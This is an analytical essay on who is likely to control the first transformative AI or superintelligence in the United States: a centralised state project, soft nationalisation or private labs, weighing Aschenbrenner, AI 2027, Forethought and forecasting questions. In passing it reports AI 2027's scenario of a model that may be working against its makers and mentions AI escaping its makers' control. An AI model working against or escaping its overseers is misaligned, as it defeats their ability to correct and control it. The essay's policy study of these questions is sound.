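# How likely is it that governments, public-private arrangements or private labs will build superintelligence? Probability estimates and their justification

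## Four outcomes and what it takes to tell them apart

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They are working towards such systems, but it is an open question whether they will still be in charge when one arrives. A government might take over their work or start its own project. It might leave the labs in private hands but govern them closely, or it might remain a customer and an ordinary regulator. It is also possible that transformative AI will never be built.

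Being in charge means deciding whether to start, continue or stop training the system, and who may use it and for what.

Policy planners care who will hold those decisions because much of their work is useful in only one of these futures. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out four priorities and seven safety features for a project under the direct control of the US government. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas.) If private labs build superintelligence first, most of that design work would go unused, and the same effort might have done more good in rules for company boards and auditors. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), a report on a forecasting workshop at the think tank IAPS, noted that policy researchers already bet implicitly on which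 future will happen. They also warned that overconfident talk of an imminent American project could push other countries to start their own.

One response is to prepare for every outcome instead of estimating how likely each one is. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* comes close to this. It says it is very unclear whether centralising would be good, leans towards bad because centralising would concentrate power, and advises researchers to improve whichever arrangement comes about rather than make a single project more likely. That seems sensible, but a planner who follows the advice still has to divide a budget between outcomes, and the division should depend partly on how likely each one is.

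### The outcomes

In a centralised state project, a government decides when training starts and stops and obtains the finished model to use as it sees fit. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In a modern version, the Department of Energy might gather the research teams of three labs at one secure site. An official would authorise the training run, and the government would then receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The project doesn't need a state site, though. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions three ways to set up a national project: nationalising the existing developers, creating an independent government project, or forming a public-private partnership. Hard nationalisation, where the state takes majority ownership or comprehensive control of a lab, is therefore only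 one route to a centralised project.

Soft nationalisation is growing state control over labs that stay privately owned, through licences, contracts, access rules, board seats or minority stakes. For example, a lab might need a federal permit for each large training run, security clearances for its senior researchers, and testing by an intelligence agency before it releases a new model to customers. Shareholders would still own the company, and its managers would still choose what to build. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) likens this arrangement to the defence industry, where firms are private but depend on the state and give it priority in a crisis.

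Under lab-led development, companies decide what to train and release, and the state acts as customer and ordinary regulator. The heads of the largest AI companies agreed to something close to this at the White House on 29 September 2026, when they signed a "morally binding" commitment to police themselves. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and provides for no public authority that could receive reports or impose sanctions. If that arrangement were still in place when transformative AI arrived, the outcome would be lab-led.

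The remaining possibility is that no transformative AI arrives in the period under discussion. In 2036, for example, nearly every office might use AI and some professions might be much smaller than before, while AI's measured effect on growth is closer to that of the personal computer than to that of steam power. The classification would be the same whether governments had nationalised a lab or left all the labs alone.

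### Why the split needs two steps

A centralised project, soft nationalisation and lab-led development differ in who controls transformative AI. In the fourth outcome, transformative AI isn't built. A forecaster who weighs all four at once will tend to mix up a disagreement about technology with one about politics.

It is cleaner to estimate first the chance that transformative AI arrives by a stated date, and then the probability of each of the three control outcomes if it does. The control probabilities are conditional, meaning that they assume transformative AI arrives by that date. Multiplying them by the chance of arrival gives unconditional probabilities, which can be much lower. For example, someone may think that transformative AI is very unlikely before 2036, but that the state would almost certainly be running it if it did arrive by then. She can consistently give a centralised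 project by that date a conditional probability close to certainty and a tiny unconditional one.

Published questions come in both kinds. Anderson-Samways and Delaney told participants to assume that AIR-10, an AI system that makes leading AI research teams ten times faster, first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, and then asked who would build it. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), a question on a forecasting platform, includes no such assumption and runs to the start of 2029, so the two figures aren't interchangeable. On Metaculus, a government rescue of a failing lab in 2028 might well count as a yes, even without transformative AI, while a state project that began in 2030 and succeeded in 2033 would come too late to count.

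The two steps are also not independent. A government would have little time to organise anything if transformative AI arrived in 2028, whereas by 2045 there will have been several elections and probably one or two crises. The shares therefore apply to a particular arrival date, and a forecaster who changes that date has to reconsider them.

### Owning a lab and controlling it

Share ownership, the usual starting point in discussions of nationalisation, is a poor guide to who controls a company. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, worth $8.9 billion, which made it the company's largest shareholder, S&P Global reported. Intel called the holding passive. According to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), the stake came with no board seat and no governance or information rights, and the government agreed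 to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government therefore gained no right to decide what Intel makes, though some analysts thought it could have indirect influence, since firms eager to please the president might order more Intel chips.

The same caution applies to the labs. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Stakes on Intel's terms would leave development lab-led, but a much smaller stake would change that if it carried a veto over training runs.

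Control without ownership is just as possible, and history gives some reason to expect it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have brought every strategically important technology with both civilian and military uses under their authority, and that they sought to control its strategic applications rather than own the underlying science. On the prediction market Manifold, the question *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* defines functional control to include the power to override the board and executives on the development or deployment of models. Read literally, however, the rules also require a no if Anthropic "remains a private entity", and it may well remain one even if officials can overrule its board.

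Observers can look at the same facts and reach opposite verdicts depending on how they define nationalisation. Tech Policy Press' *Is the age of purely private-sector AI coming to an end?* counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases and national-security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI "has already begun". The hard version in Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* requires majority ownership with voting rights, or comprehensive control of staff, executives, research and sales, and no frontier lab is close to either. The soft version in the same question is much easier to meet. It requires one condition from each of two lists, so mandatory cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's norm plus compulsory profit-sharing would be enough, even if the lab still decided every training run and every release. A hard nationalisation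 also counts automatically as a soft one, so adding the two figures would count hard nationalisation twice.

A government can have a say over a model's release but none over its training. In the United States in 2026, the government's influence is mostly over release. The Cairo Review describes a June executive order that created a voluntary 30-day channel for labs to give the government access to a model before launch, with no licence or clearance required. It also describes a temporary, government-directed restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model that the company had already judged ready. Neither gave officials a say over starting or stopping a training run. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to IFP, a US think tank, which suggests they thought the government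 lacked that capacity.

This gap matters more for transformative AI than for ordinary products. If a system speeds up AI research, the lab will use it internally, possibly for months, before selling it. Officials who can only control its release would have no say over that use.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney therefore count a project as government-led only if the government both decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model and acquires the final version, so that it can decide how, or whether, to deploy it. For the first condition, formal authority over starting and stopping is enough; officials need not choose datasets or supervise engineers. For the second, the government must be able to use its own copy as it likes, though it need not have the only one. A right to regulate how the company uses its copy is not enough. The definition of a centralised state project given above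 uses the same test.

### Two futures that fit more than one outcome

Suppose a lab voluntarily signs a contract with the Department of Defense to build a transformative system. Its own employees train the system in its own data centres, and its investors keep their shares. Anderson-Samways and Delaney would still count this as a government-led project if the contract lets officials decide when training starts and stops and gives them a copy of the model to use freely. Without the clause about stopping, the government would be just a large customer and the outcome would be lab-led. A contract that gives officials a say over security and access, but not over the training run itself, would fall in between, under soft nationalisation.

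*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the other case in a footnote. The White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run, and the president can halt the run over safety or security fears but never does. The company trains and deploys its model unhindered. This fails the test because the government never acquires the model. The footnote pairs this case with a law that obliges companies to hand over a copy of any model with certain militarily important features. That fails too, because the government plays no part in training. But the two together could pass, so two fairly modest powers, perhaps enacted years apart, might create a centralised state project that nobody announced.

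Other forecasting questions would classify these outcomes differently. Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) lists types of organisation, such as for-profit, government and university, but has no option for a company under heavy state control. Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* depends mainly on spending, so a single government project of $10 billion or more counts regardless of who controls the training.

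| Test | Lab trains under a voluntary contract | President can halt the run but never does |
|---|---|---|
| Control of training plus acquisition of the model (Anderson-Samways and Delaney) | Government-led if the contract grants both | Not government-led unless the state also obtains the model |
| Type of research group (Metaculus) | Most naturally for-profit | Most naturally for-profit |
| Majority ownership or comprehensive control (Manifold) | No | No |
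| Power to override the board (Manifold) | No, if officials merely enforce a contract | Arguably yes |
| Single project of $10 billion or more (Manifold) | Yes, if the contract is large enough | No |

The case of the passive president raises the question of whether a power should count if nobody uses it. There is a good argument that it should. Anyone can check a statute or a contract, while private influence is hard to measure, and managers who know that the White House can stop a run will plan around its wishes. But a president whose staff cannot understand the daily report cannot use the veto effectively. Anderson-Samways and Delaney go by formal authority. They considered treating state involvement as a matter of degree, which is probably more realistic, but that would have made numerical forecasts difficult to collect.

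### What a usable estimate has to state

A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether it ends in yes or no. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, points out that people who were right in substance can lose their bets because of these rules. For a forecast of who will build transformative AI, the criteria have to settle at least five things.

- The capability threshold. AIR-10 concerns research on algorithms and model designs, not hardware or the engineering of large training runs. In principle, judges could compare the output of teams that work ten weeks without modern AI with that of teams that work one week with the new system. "Transformative AI" is a much looser label. A government might also sleep through a research speed-up and wake to a more visible capability, so an estimate for one threshold does not carry over to another.
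- The date, and whether the estimate assumes arrival by then or includes the chance that nothing arrives.
- The country. In the IAPS question a system is American if its main decision-makers are US persons or companies, or if a US entity owns the intellectual property, even when the data centres are abroad. If a Chinese lab gets there first, the case drops out of the question altogether instead of counting as a no.
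- The test of control, including the period over which it applies. Anderson-Samways and Delaney count from the start of the training run until the system reaches the threshold. If the state absorbs a lab before the run, the result is a government lab; if it does so midway, it is nationalisation; and if it does so a week after the end, the project was private.
- Whether the estimate concerns the first system or a later one. Suppose that a company reaches AIR-10 in March, officials grasp in June what it has, and a state project builds the first superintelligence the following year. A forecaster who had said "private" about AIR-10 and one who had said "government" about superintelligence would both have been right.

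## The case for a centralised state project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for expecting a state project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought it insane to think the government would leave superintelligence to a San Francisco start-up.

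### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner starts from the premise that superintelligence will decide military power. He thinks that by the early 2030s it will probably have made the entire American arsenal obsolete. An adversary might have superhuman hacking, new biological weapons, or swarms of stealthy drones able to attack American nuclear forces without warning. A lead of a few months could decide a war. He accepts that AI will have civilian uses, but nuclear technology had them too, and he expects officials to put AI and nuclear technology in the same category.

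He then argues that a start-up can't protect such a system from foreign spies. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and he doubts that a private company could keep them safe once stealing them became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. Adequate security would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in sealed rooms like those used for classified material, and physical protection for the data centres. He thinks only a government can provide some of this. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) agrees about the danger, judging that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab, but adds that a national project would not be easy to set up or secure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help it may be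 impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights.

The remaining premise is that governments take charge of weapons this powerful. Aschenbrenner notes that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a complete one. He compares a lab chief in sole command of superintelligence to Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal, and is sure that people in Washington will see it that way once they regard AI as a national security issue.

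Aschenbrenner bases his timeline on earlier emergencies, in which governments did very little and then a great deal. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The government was slower to pursue the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, Enrico Fermi received about $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale American effort began only in December 1941. With AI, Aschenbrenner expects a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a lab. He expects the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way by 2028 at the latest.

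He doesn't think it has to look like nationalisation. The relationship might resemble the one between the Department of Defense and Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the government might form a joint venture with the labs and the big cloud companies. The labs would merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location. Once the danger had passed, companies would develop civilian applications privately.

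As with the voluntary defence contract, whether this would count as a centralised state project depends on the terms. Aschenbrenner also makes a much looser prediction, that the national security state will get "very heavily involved". Security clearances and a few large contracts might satisfy that prediction but would amount only to soft nationalisation. The looser prediction is far more likely to come true than the merged lab at the secure site, so a forecaster who finds the chapter persuasive should decide which of the two she accepts.

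### The prediction in December 2026

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts in *Situational Awareness* have held up much better than his political ones. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the technical forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most had come true or were on course. For instance, Aschenbrenner expected models to gain a great deal from spending longer on a problem before answering, and within months OpenAI released a model that did this. He also expected electric power, more than chips, to limit the building of data centres.

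| Aschenbrenner's prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading labs merge, more or less voluntarily | They are still rival companies |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | It has not |
| The core research team moves to a secure site | It has not |
| Democracies form a coalition to develop superintelligence | None has formed; the US has made commercial chip deals with the Gulf states |
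| The national security state gets heavily involved | Partly: the Pentagon has signed contracts with the leading labs |

Since Dubach's cut-off, the government has gained more influence over releases, including through the temporary restriction on Fable 5 described above, but there has been no merger. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*), which would be odd if they expected to be absorbed into a defence project. A secret project is just possible, since Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. But it would be hard to hide several hundred well-known researchers, and even harder to hide a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

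The prediction could still come true, since he allowed until the end of 2028. He also expected the government to be "incredibly late", so a slow start fits his account, which makes it difficult to test before the deadline. However, he expected AI capabilities to alarm officials into acting, and officials haven't responded that way even though capabilities have arrived roughly on schedule.

The Trump administration's chip policy is probably the best evidence of what it believed about AI. Dubach reports that in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a 25% levy on the revenue, and that in January 2026 his administration eased the licensing rules for these sales. A government that thought AI would soon decide wars would be unlikely to sell its main rival the equipment for it. In November 2025 the White House had compared its Genesis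 Mission, a programme that applies AI to science at the national laboratories, to the Manhattan Project, but the mission left private AI labs as they were.

Dubach argues that Aschenbrenner's approach of telling one vivid story with specific dates, instead of giving probabilities, works better for trends in computing and energy than for politics, where elections and changes of personnel can upset any schedule. That seems right, and it is a reason to treat "2027 or 2028" as the middle of a wide range.

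### Other routes to a state project

An official body soon took a similar view to Aschenbrenner's. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners listed this first among the ten of their 32 recommendations that they considered most important, and all twelve voted to approve the report. Congress created the Commission to advise it on the security implications of trade with China, so the recommendation carries some weight in Washington but is not binding.

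The detailed proposals are milder than the headline. The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for a "DX rating", the highest priority for US defence orders, which requires suppliers to serve the rated customer first. Funding and priority with suppliers would speed the companies up, but neither would let an official stop a training run, and whether the government obtained the finished model would depend on the contracts. The recommendation is good evidence that the idea of a state project has become respectable, but private labs would still lead development even if all these proposals were adopted.

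A government that did want to race would gain by pooling the country's chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimated that pooling alone would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. With public money as well, a project could reach a scale of training by the end of 2027 that Epoch had otherwise thought feasible by 2030. The annual cost would be a smaller share of GDP than NASA's budget during the Apollo programme. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could win a war, so gaining a year is a strong incentive, at least for officials who share his first premise.

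Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe a more gradual route. Their scenario follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, and they wrote it by asking repeatedly what would happen next. The state's role grows in steps:

- In late 2026 the Department of Defense quietly begins to buy cyber, data analysis and research services from OpenBrain.
- In February 2027 someone in the cabinet suggests nationalising the company. Advisers from the tech industry warn the president that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for tighter security. China steals the model's weights anyway, and military and intelligence staff join the lab's security team.
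- By May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models.
- In August, with AI now doing most of the research, officials draw up a plan to take rival companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. They would use the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president direct private production for national defence.
- In October a leaked memo reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee on which officials sit beside the company's leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive and gives up when employees protest.

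In one ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect model. In the other, the government combines the leading American AI projects under OpenBrain and brings in outside researchers.

By the test that Anderson-Samways and Delaney use, the project in this story is private during the decisive period, although readers sometimes take the story to be about nationalisation. OpenBrain's AI makes algorithmic progress four times faster in March 2027 and 25 times faster by August. Between those months the company passes something very like AIR-10, the tenfold speed-up in that workshop's question, and the committee doesn't exist until October. Until then, officials have contracts, clearances and guards, but no authority over the training. The merger in the second ending is much closer to a centralised project, but it comes after AI has taken over AI research.

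A different case for state control comes from the American left. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, called for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that a weapon of mass destruction can't stay in the hands of a few oligarchs. When readers took this as a call for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He considers nationalisation a "sovereignty question" and sees the Defense Production Act as the way to do it.

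Ackerman had set out the mechanism a year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. AI executives justify public support by claiming that American security depends on them. Ackerman argues that if AI is as vital as they say, it is too important for them to own. He expects an opportunity when the investment bubble bursts and the companies ask for help. The government could then impose contract rates barely above confiscation, or put the firms into receivership. He concedes that his proposal has little political support. He also concedes that the law may not allow outright nationalisation, since the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952.

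Schneier and Sanders also start from a financial collapse, but their argument is about public goods. If investors decide that OpenAI and Anthropic can't make money, they want the government to take over the failing companies, run their research like the national laboratories and their computing like a water utility, and open the models to the public.

Both proposals widen the range of people who might support a takeover, and a market crash could trigger one without anyone in the Pentagon being frightened. But they raise the probability of a state-built superintelligence less than they seem to. Schneier and Sanders want the public labs to give up the pursuit of AGI, which they call fanciful, and make AI useful instead. A government that followed their advice would own two frontier labs but might never use them to build a transformative system. A crash severe enough to ruin the labs would also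 suggest that such a system was further off than their investors had hoped. Ackerman's plan relies on a presidential power. Trump has talked about taking stakes in the labs, which is much less drastic than seizing them without compensation, so the plan probably has to wait for another president, in 2029 or later.

### Wanting a project and expecting one

Ackerman says what the government should do. Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive, but most of his chapter explains why the country needs a government project to keep secrets, provide a sane chain of command, and slow down for safety when rival companies wouldn't. These are reasons to expect a project only if officials find them convincing and manage to act on them. He admits he has no illusions about the government's competence, so the step from "we need it" to "it will happen" is less secure than his tone suggests.

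The arguments against a centralised project are also about its merits. Forethought's worry about concentrated power is partly that a single project would have no Western competitors to expose its abuses and would make a coup easier. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes political control of AI in general. Either could be right about the harm and the project could still go ahead. Arguments about merit change the forecast only if they persuade the people who decide, as the advisers in *AI 2027* persuade the president.

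A forecast can also affect what people want. Aschenbrenner argues that if the project is inevitable, it should start early, while there is time to secure the labs and prepare the officials. Forethought accepts that inference but denies that the project is inevitable. If enough officials believed it was inevitable, they might bring it about, even though some of them would have preferred to avoid it.

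### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if Aschenbrenner's premises about military importance are true, they are also true of electricity, and no government launched a Manhattan Project for it. Electricity spread quickly, countries that had it became far stronger than countries that didn't, and no modern army could equip itself without it. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet are also very important to armed forces, and in the United States private companies supply most of them, with the military as one customer among many.

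Governments could do this because they only had to guard the last few steps. Anyone can generate electricity, but nobody can build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain the state oversees. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *Soft Nationalization* calls the idea of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive", because private investors have put more than $1 trillion into frontier AI and tens of thousands of people work on it.

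Whether AI is more like electricity or the atomic bomb depends on how much work remains after training. If a military has to add its own data, tools and plans before a model becomes dangerous, it can keep those additions secret and buy the model commercially. This description fits the models of 2024 fairly well but would fit a superintelligence badly, because a superintelligence could presumably build most of the tools itself. The weights would then be the valuable secret, and the giant computing clusters needed to produce them would be the hardest part to copy, as uranium enrichment is for a bomb. A government that wanted to deny the technology to a rival would start by guarding the weights and the clusters.

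Secrecy may be less useful than that comparison implies. According to Dubach, the Chinese lab DeepSeek matched an American reasoning model in January 2025 by using published research and reverse engineering, on a fraction of the usual budget. Schneier and Sanders put Chinese and open-source competitors only a few months behind the leaders in August 2026. If rivals can catch up without stealing anything, moving American researchers into secure facilities achieves less. But a small lead also tends to frighten people, which could strengthen the case for pooling chips.

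An appendix to Forethought's paper considers three arguments that centralisation is inevitable. One is that training will become so expensive that only a single project can pay for it. Forethought replies that rising costs suggest fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the market evenly and both make a profit. Competition may also produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated spending, and antitrust law discourages monopoly.

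Another argument is that the first lab to automate its own research will pull so far ahead that all power ends up with it anyway. Forethought takes this danger seriously but thinks governments could prevent it by putting outside overseers into the lab, requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or making it sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Officials could therefore avoid a single project, but they might not choose to. A president who learns that one company could soon overpower everyone else may find it simpler to take charge of that company than to design a market for its weights, and security officials would hate the idea of selling weights at all.

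The third argument, which is closest to Aschenbrenner's, is that national security will eventually make the government centralise development. Forethought agrees that the government will very likely want to be heavily involved, but replies that it could do so through defence contracts and public-private partnerships, without a single project. Security concerns need not lead to centralisation, because Washington could protect several labs or oblige them to protect themselves, and one large project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since Aschenbrenner also expects contracts and a joint venture. They disagree about whether the labs would merge and who would give the orders. Forethought still considers centralisation plausible and admits that it isn't very close to the US government.

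A defender of Aschenbrenner can reply that all these objections treat AI as an ordinary technology. Costs, antitrust law and the convenience of private suppliers would matter much less to officials who believed that an AI system in a San Francisco data centre might within a year disable the country's nuclear forces or escape its makers' control. Officials who now allow chip sales to China might then accept almost any expense or legal risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that the Defense Production Act might let them claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody outside a government project could train frontier models, without nationalising any company, though lawyers dispute this.

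The reply is strong, but it shifts the uncertainty to other steps. A centralised project then requires that officials become convinced of the danger, that they respond with a single project under their own command, that Congress and the courts allow it, and that all this happens before a lab finishes the system. Dubach compares such an argument to a circuit wired in series, where one failed component cuts the current. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 41%. At 90% each, it is still only 66%. These figures are illustrative, but a centralised project is close to "inevitable" only if every step is extremely likely.

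Fear would raise the odds of all the political steps at once. It would help less with the last step, because officials may not be frightened enough to act until superintelligence has been built. They would have time if AI that could do most office jobs arrived, and alarmed them, several years before AI that could carry out AI research by itself. If the two arrived within months of each other, a response as fast as the one to Covid might just be quick enough, but one as slow as the early atomic bomb programme, which took more than two years to get going, would be too late. Aschenbrenner himself says that the open question is when the government will act, and adds that if a lab developed superintelligence tomorrow, "of course the Feds would step in". He may well be right, but in that case a private lab would already have built the first superintelligence.

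## The case for soft nationalisation

People who expect soft nationalisation agree with Aschenbrenner that the US government won't leave superintelligence to a start-up, but disagree with him about how it will intervene. It could put inspectors inside a lab, require a permit for each large training run or take a seat on the board. Any of these would be quicker and cheaper than running the lab, so officials will probably try them first.

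### What the state wants

Security officials worry about cyberattacks, new weapons and Chinese access to American models. They care much less about what a lab charges for its coding assistant or what it builds for hospitals. Owning the lab would make the government responsible for these commercial decisions too, while adding little to its power over the security risks.

Government ownership of the labs would also do damage and face legal obstacles. Google DeepMind, for instance, belongs to a company worth more than $1 trillion that has built its long-term plans around AI, and shareholders would fight any attempt to separate the lab from it. Many American policymakers believe that private competition explains their country's lead in AI, so they may think a takeover would put that lead at risk.

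Supporters of the soft nationalisation model therefore expect gradual escalation. Policymakers take superintelligence much less seriously than researchers at the labs do, and may need three to five years to catch up. Until then, they will respond to each new concern with whichever limited power seems to address it. They would nationalise a lab outright only as a last resort.

### The levers

A lever is any specific power that increases the state's control over a lab. The model has 13 groups of levers, covering management, operations, security and finance.

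Management levers put officials inside the company. The mildest is a permanent liaison, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at power plants, who can gather information but can't forbid anything. Officials would have more power on a joint committee that managed the lab, modelled on the War Industries Board of the First World War. They could also appoint directors and executives, as the government did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. The value of a board seat depends on its votes and on what the board discusses, because directors who see only budgets and product plans may not hear about a training run until it is over.

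Operational levers act on the work itself. The government could require labs to report large training runs, then to seek approval for them, then to hold a renewable licence. It could also ban a line of research. A partial precedent is the American moratorium on funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Other levers restrict customers, uses and computing power, for example through a list of permitted buyers or permits for the newest chips. Approval for training runs and control over chips give the state the most power, because they let it influence whether a system is built as well as whether it is sold.

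Security levers let the state decide who may work on a model and who may learn about it. The state could require clearances, restrict researchers' foreign travel, classify results, set rules for guarding the weights, or insist that a federal agency be able to switch a system off. These are probably the easiest levers to justify in public, since few politicians will oppose protection against espionage. They also give officials more power than they seem to, because an official who can withdraw a clearance can remove a chief scientist.

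Financial levers range from a minority stake to a full purchase. A golden share, which carries a veto over major decisions, falls between the two. The US government created the railway Conrail in 1976 and took a majority of General Motors in 2009, and it has used financial levers heavily of late. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counted stakes in 40 companies, nearly all acquired in little over a year, and described them as bids for control. Eichensehr and Deeks (2026), in *National Security and the New Command Economy*, list the charge on chip sales to China alongside such stakes.

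Unlike its passive stake in Intel, the government's golden share in U.S. Steel gave it a say in how the company ran a factory. According to the Cato Institute's *Uncle Sam Shareholder*, President Trump used that share within months, when U.S. Steel announced a pause in steel production at an Illinois plant, even though the company planned to keep paying the workers.

The proposals for AI labs differ in the same way. OpenAI has offered the government 5% of the company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own 50% of the large AI companies and, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, to use voting shares and board seats to block harmful decisions. Trump told *TIME* only that he "might" take stakes, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take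 a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A 5% holding without special rights would bring the state money but no say over training. Sanders's plan would let the government's directors veto decisions, if they were willing to.

Supporters of soft nationalisation expect governments to combine methods of control. In one of their scenarios, American intelligence learns in late 2029 that China is developing swarms of autonomous combat drones. The US government responds by funding military AI projects at the labs, requiring security clearances, limiting the export of research, placing its own people on the labs' boards, and introducing permits for advanced chips. The labs stay private, and the measures as described do not amount to a centralised state project.

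### Stages and triggers

The Cairo Review puts similar levers in sequence. Washington first seeks visibility into the labs, which report incidents and large computing clusters, meet security requirements and submit models for evaluation. Some of this already happens through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models with the labs' cooperation.

The next stage is conditional permission, in which officials gain access to frontier training runs, hold back some deployments, restrict the release of weights, and have a say over dangerous capabilities in hacking and biology. The stage after that is operational integration, in which labs do part of their development in classified settings and come to depend on defence and intelligence contracts. The government directs some of the labs' capacity and gives them priority for chips and electricity. According to the Cairo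 Review, hard nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these measures fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

It lists four triggers that could push Washington towards operational integration or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer considers general release unsafe.
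- Officials lose sight of what the labs are doing. They might learn too late about a major training run, or be unable to evaluate a new capability for themselves.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting or strategic warning, and so demand guaranteed access and the right to override the developer.
- A foreign shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, appears to threaten the American lead.

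Military dependence seems the most likely of these triggers, because it can grow one contract at a time without anyone deciding on it. Loss of visibility is less reassuring than it looks, because officials might not learn that a lab has built a transformative system until it is too late to prevent it.

The Cairo Review treats Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, as an early example of the threshold trigger. The government responded in June 2026 with the voluntary 30-day channel described above, which the Review calls "state access without formal state control". This partly fits the theory, since officials reacted to a frightening model but chose a mild measure.

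Governments can also reduce their involvement. In 2023 President Biden required companies that trained large models to share their safety-test results. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* calls this the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI development, but the rule was gone by the time the paper appeared in 2025. The government later brought back a voluntary form of this visibility, although models had become much more capable in the meantime, so a change of president can evidently matter as much as progress in the technology.

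### Informal pressure

Governments don't always need new laws to gain influence over AI labs. Suppose two officials visit each leading lab and say their superiors would like to follow its progress. They add that the visit is unofficial and that they hope to keep it that way, because Congress would turn the matter into a political spectacle. A lab that depends on Washington for permits, contracts and chips has good reason to cooperate. The officials can ask for a little more on each visit, until the government is ready to take formal control or decides it doesn't need to.

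This kind of pressure takes only a few people and no vote, and several agencies could apply it at once. Officials might be able to threaten to use existing laws on exporting military technology, though how those laws apply to AI is uncertain. The argument that governments are too slow is also weaker here, because a department that would need two years to write a regulation can make a phone call the same day.

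Something like soft nationalisation may already be happening. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also reports that the administration asked labs to pause work on mathematics that might help to break encryption. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes reports of such a request. VandeHei names no sources for the hidden vetting, so there is reason for some caution about his account, but it is close to what we would expect if the argument were right.

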